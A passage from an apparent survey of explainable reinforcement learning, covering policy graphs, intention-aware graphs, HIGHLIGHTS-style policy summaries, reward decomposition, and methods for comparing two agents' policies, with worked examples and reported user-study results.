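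For large games, Luss and colleagues include only states within a few moves of a starting position. They tested this approach on a small version of Pac-Man with two policies, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. The 32 participants, who had technical backgrounds, saw explanations based on strategic states and on VIPER's rules, and had to say which policy each one described. They were significantly more accurate with strategic states, and rated fewer than 5% of those explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% for VIPER.

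Telling apart policies with different goals helps a buyer choose an agent. But the buyer may have to choose between two agents that both hunt the ghost, one more competently than the other, and their meta-states could easily look the same. Meta-states also leave out the action in each state, so a developer who sees that the agent fails to reach a door still has to find the wrong move.

### What, how and why

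Intermediate goals can also come from the person who wants the explanation. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, let an observer propose *desires*, each consisting of a set of states and an action to take there. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup, one desire is to use the serving counter while holding soup. The *intention* $I_d(s)$ is the probability that an agent in state $s$ will go on to fulfil desire $d$:

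$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

Here $p$ runs over all routes through the graph from $s$ to a state where the desire can be fulfilled, and $a_d$ is the action that fulfils it. If the agent reaches the counter with soup 80% of the time and then serves it 90% of the time, the intention is 0.72. The terms "desire" and "intention" come from human psychology, but the calculation requires only the observed frequencies of moves.

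The same graph then answers three questions:

- *What does the agent intend to do?* List every desire with an intention above a chosen threshold. In one state, the answer is to serve soup, with an intention of 0.82.
- *How will it do so?* Follow the arrows to the group with the highest intention at each step. From that state, the agent picks up the soup, moves right, moves down and serves it.
- *Why this action?* Calculate whether the action raises the expected intention. If not, it may still be a gamble that sometimes does.

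Raising the threshold makes the answers more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributed an intention to an agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled 91% of these intentions. In another, the graph attributed an intention to agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15% of the time.

These percentages come from the graph itself, so they don't show whether the graph matches the policy. In one kitchen, an agent that followed the graph scored nothing until the description of each state included the partner's position, and then it did about as well as the original agent. Yet the measures of intention barely differed between the descriptions. Developers who rely on intentions should therefore run the graph-following test too.

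Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found a fault by plotting an agent's intentions over time and looking for stretches where they were missing or unfulfilled. In one stretch, the agent was holding soup next to the serving counter but kept trying to pick up an onion. They suspect that it had learned to clear onions from the counter and had never encountered one while holding soup. They suggest further training for such cases but did not try it. In another stretch, the agent did nothing useful because its partner hadn't passed it a plate, so unexplained behaviour isn't always the agent's fault.

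*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 recorded drives. It defines safe desires and also unsafe ones, such as failing to brake at medium or high speed when pedestrians are ahead. A developer can then check how likely the car is to do this from any group of states. However, the data doesn't include the colour of traffic lights, so the method treats them all as red, and a car that correctly drives through a green light seems to ignore the signal. Developers can also check only for faults that someone has defined.

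### Where rare faults disappear

These graphs are readable because they combine states, but combining is most likely to hide rare states. In the warehouse example, suppose that one of the 40 loaded moves starts on a wet floor, which lowers the expected return by 6. Carrying a parcel also made a difference of 6 and scored 3, but the wet floor scores only 6 × √(0.025 × 0.975) = 0.94. This is below the threshold, so the method keeps wet and dry floors in the same group. Because of the square root, the score is at most half of the expected change in return when a feature changes, and far less if the feature is rare, although Topin and Veloso interpret it as the whole change.

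Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example with a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. Its policy is perfect. It always goes up on green, goes left on yellow, and chooses at random between left, right and down on red. A graph that groups green with yellow shows the agent going left 91% of the time and up 9% in that group. An agent that always took the group's most common action would never earn a reward.

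Graphs are often judged by the average uncertainty about the next action, and this grouping still scores better on that measure than one that keeps green separate. The paper gives 0.71 bits for the bad grouping and 0.89 for the good one. The frequencies above instead give about 0.95 and 1.15, respectively. Most of the uncertainty comes from the random choice on red, which has no effect on the return.

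More detailed groups would keep more of the rare states, but the graph would be harder to read and each probability would be estimated from fewer observations. Some states may not be in the records at all. The Overcooked agent got stuck with the onion in a state that was missing from its graph. Training records can help because they may include states that the finished policy avoids, such as cell 3 in the corridor with two treasures.

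If there are few enough states, they don't need to be grouped. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) studies agents that have to reach different goals on a grid, and draws an arrow from each state to the next one under the policy. For one goal, the arrows from nearly every square lead to it. For another, on which the agent fails completely, the arrows form disconnected regions. In other cases, some arrows lead to a competing end point where the agent gets stuck. Unlike an average success rate, the graph shows a developer which starting squares lead to failure and where the agent ends up. It doesn't show what went wrong in training.

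## Summaries of behaviour, alone and combined with other explanations

A policy graph can lose a rare state by averaging it with common ones. A *policy summary* avoids averaging by showing people a few recorded moments of the agent, usually as short video clips. Viewers then infer how the agent behaves the rest of the time. Watching the agent directly can take much longer, since a self-driving car may spend an hour in traffic before it does anything informative. A summary saves viewers that time if it contains informative moments.

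### Choosing the clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, look for moments in which a wrong action would be costly. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same quantity that VIPER uses to weight its training data. The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays:

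1. At each step, calculate the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary still has room, add the state. If it is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it then replaces.
3. Save the steps just before and after the state, so that viewers see the context.
4. After adding a state, consider no others for the next 50 steps, so that clips don't overlap.

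In their experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 steps each, chosen from 50 games. Each clip ended ten steps after the important state. If a far more important state comes 30 steps after one that has just entered the summary, the summary leaves it out, because the first state's clip has already ended and the fourth rule doesn't allow a new clip so soon.

Suppose Pac-Man meets three important states, far apart in the game, and the summary has room for two:

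| State, in order | Highest Q-value | Lowest Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost close behind | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Power pill within reach | 450 | 250 | 200 |
| Another ghost close behind | 380 | 100 | 280 |

The first two states fill the summary. The third state is more important than the power pill state and replaces it, so viewers see two similar escapes and don't learn whether the agent uses power pills. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV prevents this by comparing each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. The second ghost escape is then compared with the first and left out because it is less important, so the power pill state stays.

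Both versions rely on the agent's own Q-values. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are deadly might, when next to one, assign a value of 400 to the best action and 390 to the worst. The importance would be only 10, so the summary would leave out the clip that would expose the fault. To reduce this problem, Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

### Picking a player from five clips

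Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. People watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Correct choices earned them a small bonus. The first study had 40 participants and the second had 48. Across all pairs of agents, the odds of choosing the better one changed as follows:

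| Study | Summaries compared | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| First | HIGHLIGHTS instead of the first five clips of play | 12.1 |
| First | HIGHLIGHTS instead of random clips | 2.4 |
| Second | HIGHLIGHTS instead of random clips | 3.1 |
| Second | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead of random clips | 5.2 |

For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, multiplying the odds by 2.4 would raise this to 78%. The opening clips did so badly partly because the best agent took more risks early in the game, which viewers mistook for poor play.

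HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version only in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. People often explained that choice by pointing to a clip in which the weakest agent gets eaten, so the advantage may depend on whether the five clips happen to include one like it. People also couldn't tell when a summary had helped them. In one comparison in the first study, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

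These results support using summaries to help choose between agents. However, HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, and Amitai and Amir warn that two agents of very different ability can look alike if they act similarly in the most important states.

### Frogs with built-in faults

A large gap in Q-values is only one reason to show a moment. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select clips in four other ways:

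- *Frequency*: states the agent visits very often or very rarely.
- *Certainty*: states in which the agent nearly always takes the same action, or in which it varies. The measure is 0 if it always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all actions equally often.
- *Highs and lows*: states that the agent values at least as much as every state it has moved to from there, or at most as much.
- *Sequences*: the likeliest route from a low to a high, which shows how the agent gets out of trouble.

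They tested these on Frogger, a game in which frogs have to cross a road and then a river to reach lilypads. One of their three agents was tuned to play well, and the other two had faults. The "high-vision" frog noticed cars from too far away, and the "fear-water" frog received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river instead of the usual 200. In 2,000 test games, the agents lost their lives in very different ways:

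| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Sequeira and Gervasio then showed people summaries of each agent and asked them to judge its abilities. No single way of choosing clips worked for every agent. People who saw only good or only bad moments formed the wrong expectations. For example, clips of the high-vision frog reaching a lilypad would not show that 70% of its lost lives came from running out of moves, as the table reports. A mix of frequent and rare states gave people an accurate idea of an agent's general ability, and the short sequences gave them an accurate idea of its strategy.

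A developer also has to decide whether to record the agent during training or after it. As with policy graphs, recordings from training can cover more situations but represent the finished policy less well. For example, a clip of a frog drowning may show a fault that later training removed.

### The best and worst that could happen

Someone worried about a particular situation may want to know what could follow from it, even if nothing like it appears in the recordings. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Saulières, Cooper and Bannay address this with three short scenarios that start from the same state and show the best, worst and most probable cases. The agent follows its policy in all three, and only the chance outcomes in the environment differ.

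The number of possible sequences grows so quickly with the length of a scenario that finding the exact best or worst case can take far too long. Saulières and colleagues therefore treat the environment as a second agent. They train a hostile version to minimise the first agent's reward and a favourable version to maximise it, using the same learning algorithm that produced the policy. For the most probable case, they choose the most likely outcome at every step.

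One of their tests is Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. Each move takes the agent in the intended direction or to either side, with a one-third chance of each. From one square on an 8 × 8 map, the hostile environment got the agent into a hole in three moves. That exact sequence has a chance of about 1 in 27, and viewers need this figure to avoid mistaking the worst case for a likely one.

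In the other test, four drones have to cover as much of a windy area as possible without crashing. The policy averaged 11.69 out of a possible 12 points in late training, so there was little sign of a problem in its return. However, in the worst-case scenario from one starting arrangement, two drones crashed within six steps. This is useful to a developer or a cautious buyer, who could not have learned it from the average.

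Saulières and colleagues checked each scenario against 10,000 random ones from the same start. Averaged over several starting positions, the worst-case scenario was at least as bad as 100% of the random ones on a small frozen lake, 83% on the larger lake and 94% with the drones. The weak results on the larger lake came from areas the agent had rarely explored, where a developer might well expect to find faults.

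On another map, which had a safe route, the hostile environment learned nothing because it never pushed the agent into a hole. Saulières and colleagues call this strong evidence of a good policy. It is weaker evidence than a crash would be of a bad policy, because a crash proves that crashes are possible, while failing to find one may only mean that the hostile environment was poorly trained. The researchers ran no tests with people.

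### Two ways to read an example

Two viewers can draw different conclusions from the same clip. If the clip shows a robot turning right towards a blue square, one viewer may conclude that the robot turns right in places like this, and another that its goal is to reach blue squares. When the blue square is on the left, the first viewer predicts a right turn and the second a left turn.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, build these two kinds of reader into the choice of examples. An *imitation learning* reader copies the agent's action from similar states. An *inverse reinforcement learning* reader works out which rewards the agent is pursuing and then plans accordingly. The best summary for a given kind of reader solves

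$$\max_{T}\ \rho\bigl(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\bigr) \quad \text{with } |T| = k$$

where $T$ is a set of $k$ examples, $M$ is the assumed kind of reader, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy that such a reader would infer from the examples, and $\pi^*$ is the agent's real policy. The function $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are.

Lage and colleagues gave 147 people one of the two kinds of summary and asked them to predict the agent's action in nine new states. In one task, the agent chose among four drug treatments for simulated HIV patients on the basis of six blood markers, with all medical names disguised. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles. The table compares people with a computer program that reads examples in exactly the way the summary assumes:

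| Summary designed for | HIV, people | HIV, matching program | Grid, people | Grid, matching program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying similar cases | 45% | 67% | 38% | 78% |
| Working out the goal | 33% | 78% | 37% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the grid. In the HIV task, the summary that was best for its matching program was the worse one for people. Their own accounts suggest why, as 78% described comparing a patient with similar ones and only one person described working out what a treatment was for.

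In the grid, 27% of people described working out the goal and 15% described copying, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who worked out the goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, and those who copied predicted 27%. Since people chose their own approach, some of this gap may reflect ability or effort. Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more in unfamiliar domains. If so, a doctor and a programmer might need different summaries of the same agent.

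Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is also risky when the agent is faulty. Inverse reinforcement learning finds rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible, so it tends to interpret mistakes as preferences. A viewer who interprets clips this way might conclude that a frog that keeps running out of moves doesn't want to cross the road, when its vision is poorly calibrated.

### What an action is for

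Even a well-chosen clip leaves out the agent's reasons, and Sequeira and Gervasio themselves say that their summaries are not explanations. *Reward decomposition* adds part of what is missing. It splits the expected return into named parts, such as speed and safety, and gives each part its own Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $C$ is the set of parts. The agent's network learns a separate estimate for each part and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry in the right-hand lane:

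| Action | Changing lanes | Speed | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Overtake | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

When the car overtakes, it gains 4 from speed and 2 from changing lanes, which together only just outweigh the loss of 5 from leaving the right-hand lane. A chart of these numbers shows the trade-off, whereas a video shows only the car overtaking.

The agent uses these same numbers to decide, so the explanation does not rely on a surrogate that could differ from the policy. The numbers are still estimates, and a badly trained agent may predict speed that it never achieves. The developer also has to split the reward into meaningful parts before training. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this need not reduce performance, since agents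 with and without the split earned similar rewards in their motorway simulator.

For debugging, the decomposition can narrow down the possible causes of a fault without identifying the exact one. If drowning were a separate part of the frog's reward, its enormous penalty would stand out at the river bank. The two faulty corridor robots would be harder to tell apart because their expected rewards are similar. In cell 2, the robot with the low discount factor expects 1 from the small treasure and 0.9 from the large one, while the robot with clipped rewards expects 1 and 0.98.

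### Clips and reward bars together

Septon and colleagues tested whether people understand an agent better with a summary, with reward bars or with both. They trained four agents to drive on a motorway and three to play Pac-Man, each with different priorities. Each participant saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. Participants then compared pairs of rewards, such as speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. After screening, the motorway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159.

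The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS on its own helped in the Pac-Man study but not in the motorway study. People shown bars for randomly chosen moments did better than people shown HIGHLIGHTS videos. When people already had the bars, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues did see signs of a benefit when an agent's priorities were close together. The share of correct answers for two such agents was:

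| Agent | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random moments with bars | HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that values speed most | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man that values ghosts most | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

These differences are only suggestive, because the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so even the best Pac-Man group did no better than chance.

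The bars also had an advantage in this test, because they show almost exactly what the questions were about. Septon and colleagues accept that the method may have suited the task too well. A test of whether people can predict the next action or find a fault might give a different result.

The bars apply to a single state, so the groups with bars saw still images, while the other groups saw videos. The improvement is therefore the net effect of adding bars and removing movement. People with both explanations did at least as well as the others, so there was no clear sign of overload. They were no more satisfied than people with only one of the two, even where they did better.

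### When the extra explanation is a saliency map

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most influence the agent's choice. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined such maps with summaries in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. Septon and colleagues report that the summaries helped people but the maps added little. One explanation is that a layperson can't tell from a highlighted ghost whether the agent is trying to eat it or escape from it. Another is that the maps were laid over moving video, where details are hard to take in.

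In an earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) gave 124 non-experts saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither to explain an agent in a simple strategy game. Only the group with both explanations understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. This does not show that two explanations are better than one, because bars alone could narrowly miss significance and bars with maps narrowly reach it, with a negligible difference between them. To show that the maps add something, the group with both would have to do significantly better than the group with only bars.

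The evidence from these three studies is mixed. Reward bars clearly improved on a summary when the question was what the agent valued, but saliency maps did little for people who already had a summary. An added explanation seems to help when it supplies information that the user's question requires and the first explanation lacks.

### Replaying the alternative

Reward bars show what the agent expects from each action, but not what would happen if it took that action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combines them with videos that compare the result of the agent's action with that of a different one. In the lorry example, viewers could watch the car overtake and then watch it stay behind.

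The two explanations could complement each other in debugging. If the bars show a large expected gain in speed from overtaking but in the video the car gets stuck behind another lorry, the agent's estimate may be wrong. If the estimate matches the video but the behaviour is still undesirable, the developer should look at the rewards instead. A single replay can be misleading, however, because Q-values are averages over all the possible outcomes.

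The choice of alternative matters too, as it did for the rankings of important decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the method chooses alternatives by a rule of thumb and works only for separate actions such as "left" and "right", not for continuous ones such as the angle of a steering wheel.

### Letting a language model choose the explanation

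If different questions need different explanations, users need a way to find the right one. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses cooperating language models for this. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the system selects a suitable explanation tool, runs it and presents the result in words and charts. The tools cover questions about which features matter, what the agent predicts will happen, and what would happen if it acted differently.

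This unifies the interface, but the explanations behind it remain separate. It doesn't show every explanation to every user, which should reduce the risk of overload. *TalkToAgent* reports that, in tests on a system of four connected water tanks, the language models matched questions to tools accurately and produced counterfactuals with fewer failures.

Even when the language model chooses the right tool, what it writes about the tool's output could be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues found that people are poor at noticing false statements in such explanations. Users must also specify the alternative action, behaviour or policy they want to examine. The system can't yet work out which change would produce a result the user would have preferred, so a developer who knows only that the tanks overflow has to guess what the agent should have done instead.

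## Explaining the difference between two policies

Anyone choosing between two agents needs to know where they differ, but most explanations cover one agent at a time. Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries can make two good agents look alike because, as Amitai and Amir point out, competent agents tend to find the same moments important and to act alike in them. And if the summaries show different situations, the viewer doesn't learn what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

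### Letting the agents part ways

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, puts both agents in the same situations:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm looks up the action that the other agent, the Disagreer, would take.
2. If the actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for five or ten steps, and the algorithm records where it goes.
3. The game returns to the state of disagreement, and the Leader plays on.
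4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which states come up.

The summary consists of the five disagreements with the highest scores, leaving out near-duplicates. Viewers see both continuations on the screen together.

A score based only on the state of disagreement could be misleading. Two cars may disagree strongly about which side to overtake on and be back in the same position seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement by where it leads. They rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and take the highest one in a state as that agent's rating of the state. The score is

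$$\bigl|V(x_L) - V(x_D)\bigr|, \qquad V(x) = V^L(x) + V^D(x)$$

where $x_L$ and $x_D$ are the states the Leader and the Disagreer end up in, and $V^L$ and $V^D$ are the two agents' ratings.

Suppose two cars disagree about whether to overtake a lorry:

| Reason for the disagreement | Ratings of the Leader's end state (Leader, Disagreer) | Ratings of the Disagreer's end state (Leader, Disagreer) | Score |
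|---|---|---|---|
| The Disagreer makes a mistake | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 |
| The cars have different priorities | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0 |

The score is high when both agents agree on which end state is better, which helps identify the more capable agent. But when each agent rates its own end state highly and the other's poorly, the ratings cancel out and the summary omits the disagreement, which a buyer choosing between a fast car and a cautious one would want to see.

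The algorithm also finds disagreements only in states that one of the agents visits. It would therefore miss the difference between the two faulty corridor robots, which shows only in cell 3.

### Three frogs and three cars

Amitai and Amir first tested whether people could pick the better of two Frogger agents. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, one that detected cars too late averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. The 74 participants compared all three pairs, using either DISAGREEMENTS or a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and earned a bonus for correct choices.

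People made significantly more correct choices with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for every pair of frogs. The p-values were about 0.00002 for both comparisons with the expert and 0.018 for the two weaker frogs. (The paper prints the smaller values as 1.6⁻⁵ and 1.7⁻⁵, presumably omitting the "× 10".) People who saw HIGHLIGHTS struggled even when one frog scored twice as much as the other. Amitai and Amir suspect that these participants were misled by one clip in which the expert jumped between logs and looked indecisive.

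DISAGREEMENTS selects different moments from HIGHLIGHTS and also shows both agents together, and either difference could explain the result. The experiment can't separate the two effects because no group saw the frogs side by side in randomly chosen situations. The order of the two weaker frogs is also less certain than the expert's lead, because each average comes from only ten games.

In the second experiment, 45 people used both kinds of summary to judge which of two cars on a motorway showed more of a given trait. One car had been rewarded for speed and a clear road ahead, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and a third for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS in one of the two comparisons (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir think this was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show the distance-keeping car only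 in the right-hand lane.

In the other comparison, DISAGREEMENTS also had unlucky clips, which showed the clear-road car in an empty lane, where it drove fast and seemed careless about distance. People did worse on that question than with HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly. With only five clips, viewers' conclusions can easily depend on chance. The study also took its correct answers from the cars' reward functions, so a viewer who rightly noticed that a car had failed to learn what its rewards encouraged would have been marked wrong.

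Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction, even where DISAGREEMENTS clearly led to better choices.

### Ability or preference?

A learner and an experienced driver will disagree at many junctions, but so will two experienced drivers if one of them is in a hurry. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to tell these cases apart. They attribute a disagreement to preference if it meets three conditions:

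- *Confidence*: each policy strongly favours its own action. A formula called softmax turns a policy's Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The largest share, averaged over the two policies, must exceed 0.8.
- *Similar prospects*: the policies' ratings of the current state, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than 0.1.
- *Similar satisfaction*: each policy then runs for up to ten steps and rates the state it has reached. These two ratings must also differ by less than 0.1.

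In the lorry example, the cars with different priorities each rate their own end state 0.9, so they meet the last condition. When the Disagreer makes a mistake, the ratings are 0.9 and 0.3, and the method rejects the disagreement as a difference in ability. The method can therefore keep the disagreement over priorities, which DISAGREEMENTS gives a score of 0.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane next to another vehicle. They compared a cautious car, which slows down and merges behind, with cars that had earned increasing rewards for progress:

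| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious car | Attributed to preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The car with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other vehicle, and the rest merged in front, so the method correctly identified which cars had a different strategy. It found no differences in preference between cars with the same rewards and the same amount of training, although each such pair disagreed at least 1,843 times. So the number of disagreements alone is a poor measure of how much two policies differ. The method also found no differences in preference in comparisons with a car that had a tenth of the training.

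All three conditions rely on the agents' own estimates. A badly trained agent that overrates its position could seem as satisfied as a good one, and the method would then classify its incompetence as a preference. The confidence condition is also easier to meet than it seems, because softmax depends on the scale of the Q-values. The car earns 1,000 for merging, yet an action whose Q-value is only 3 points above each of the other four gets a softmax value of 0.83.

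The method then compares the states the two policies reach and lists the features that differ significantly. According to the result, the cautious policy prefers states with smaller x, y, heading and speed and a larger steering angle. A buyer could understand the lower speed, but probably not the heading or the steering angle. The list also doesn't include the size of any difference. Gajcin and colleagues did not test these explanations on people.

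### Contrasting the consequences

Buyers may find it easier to compare what happens to the agents than to compare coordinates. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that lets a user ask why an agent follows its policy instead of another course, such as going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the question into a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user mentioned. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour.

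A simulation then runs both policies, and trained classifiers translate the results into concepts such as "in the forest" or "in a trap". If $P$ is the set of consequences of the agent's policy and $P'$ the set for the alternative, the explanation can use either of two contrasts:

$$P \setminus P' \qquad \text{or} \qquad P \mathbin{\triangle} P'$$

The left-hand contrast contains only what is unique to the agent's policy, and the right-hand contrast contains what is unique to either policy. Suppose the agent walks through a forest and reaches its goal, while the alternative ends in a trap. The left-hand contrast is "forest, goal", which omits the trap, the best reason to avoid the other route. The right-hand contrast is therefore better for comparing two agents. However, both contrasts leave out amounts. If one route has one step in the forest and the other has ten, the forest appears in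 neither contrast.

Van der Waa and colleagues asked 82 people which example explanation in each pair better helped them understand an agent in a small grid. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions, and they liked plenty of information. The best next move in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining a single action may have seemed trivial. The survey measured only preferences, which were a poor guide to usefulness in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

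### Finding where the returns diverge

If one policy has a higher return than another, a buyer may want to know where the advantage comes from. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) looks for the state where switching to a baseline policy would change the return most.

The calculation starts from the *occupancy* of each state, which is how often the agent is expected to arrive there, with later arrivals counting for less. For a policy $\pi$ and a given starting state,

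$$K^{\pi}(s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(S_{t+1} = s'), \qquad V_{\pi} = \sum_{s'} K^{\pi}(s')\,R(s')$$

The expected return $V_\pi$ is thus the reward for arriving in each state times its occupancy, added up over all states. Lee then picks a state $s$ and splits every occupancy into two parts:

$$K^{\pi}(s') = L_s^{\pi}(s') + M_s^{\pi}(s')$$

$L$ covers the time up to the first arrival in $s$, and $M$ covers everything afterwards. Now let the agent follow its own policy $\pi_0$ until it reaches $s$, and from there either continue or switch to the baseline $\pi_1$. The first part is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the *impact* of switching is

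$$I_s = \sum_{s'} \bigl[M_s^{\pi_0,\pi_0}(s') - M_s^{\pi_0,\pi_1}(s')\bigr]\,R(s')$$

where the superscripts give the policies before and after $s$. This works out as the difference between the two policies' expected returns from $s$, multiplied by the discounted chance of getting there.

Suppose a car crosses an icy bridge on 1% of its journeys and passes a motorway exit on all of them. Ignoring the discount, the impacts might be:

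| State | Chance of reaching it | Return lost by switching there | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy bridge | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Motorway exit | 100% | 2 | 2 |

Comparing the expected returns from each state would rank the bridge first, but Lee's measure ranks the exit first because the agent rarely encounters the bridge. For a buyer who crosses icy bridges every day, Lee's measure would rank the bridge first.

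The state with the highest impact is where the original policy has the greatest advantage over the baseline. States where the baseline is better have negative impacts, so a fair comparison should include those too. It should leave out states where both policies choose the same action. If the two cars behave identically for a mile before the exit and always reach it, switching policies anywhere along that mile has the same impact, apart from discounting.

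Lee demonstrated the method on a small grid and on blackjack but did not test it with people. Lee argues in the thesis that comparing two policies can help people understand the policies' relative strengths and weaknesses, which is plausible but still needs testing.

### When a complete explanation is better

A comparison can also make an explanation harder to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze from a decision tree. A complete tree gave an action at every endpoint, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the agent differed from a player called Alice, and otherwise read "same as Alice". People had to memorise Alice's rule, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

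Of 87 recruits, 36 failed the practice questions, which left 51. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | – | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
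| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | – |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | – | – |

None of the differences in accuracy is significant. Participants answered correctly more often with the contrastive tree only when it was the smaller one, and even then it wasn't significantly faster or easier to use. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, although 98% of participants could recall it. They expect contrastive trees to do better against complete trees that are too large to understand, but they didn't test any that large.

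These results are consistent with the success of DISAGREEMENTS in Frogger. Narayanan and colleagues asked what one agent would do, and learning about Alice is only an indirect way to answer that. The Frogger players had to choose between two agents and could see both on the screen, so they didn't have to memorise anything. A contrast is more likely to help when the user needs to know how two agents differ.

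### When "better" depends on the buyer

Suppose one car scores 9 for safety and 4 for speed, and another scores 6 and 8. If a buyer gives safety a weight of $w$ and speed the remaining $1 - w$, the first car is better when

$$9w + 4(1-w) > 6w + 8(1-w)$$

which is true for any $w$ above 4/7, or about 0.57. Neither car is better for everyone. Both are *Pareto-optimal* if no other car on offer is better on one score without being worse on the other.

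Many buyers couldn't put a number on $w$, but they could say which of two cars they prefer. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) works out a user's weights from such comparisons and then finds the policy that suits them best. According to the paper, comparing single runs isn't enough to reveal which policy a person prefers. For example, one car may always take 30 minutes, while another takes 20 but crashes on one trip in a thousand. A clip of each will almost certainly show the second car arriving sooner, and a buyer who prefers that clip may still want the first car. Policy summaries can mislead in the same way, because a few selected clips don't show how often anything happens.

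Seeing more behaviour at once may help people compare policies. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work compared an agent's behaviours either in groups or in pairs. When comparing groups, they gave 87% more preferences in the same time, and those preferences produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If both methods worked equally well, groups would still do better in at least seven sessions about 17% of the time, and the paper doesn't claim statistical significance. The preferences were also used to train agents, which is a different task from choosing between finished ones.

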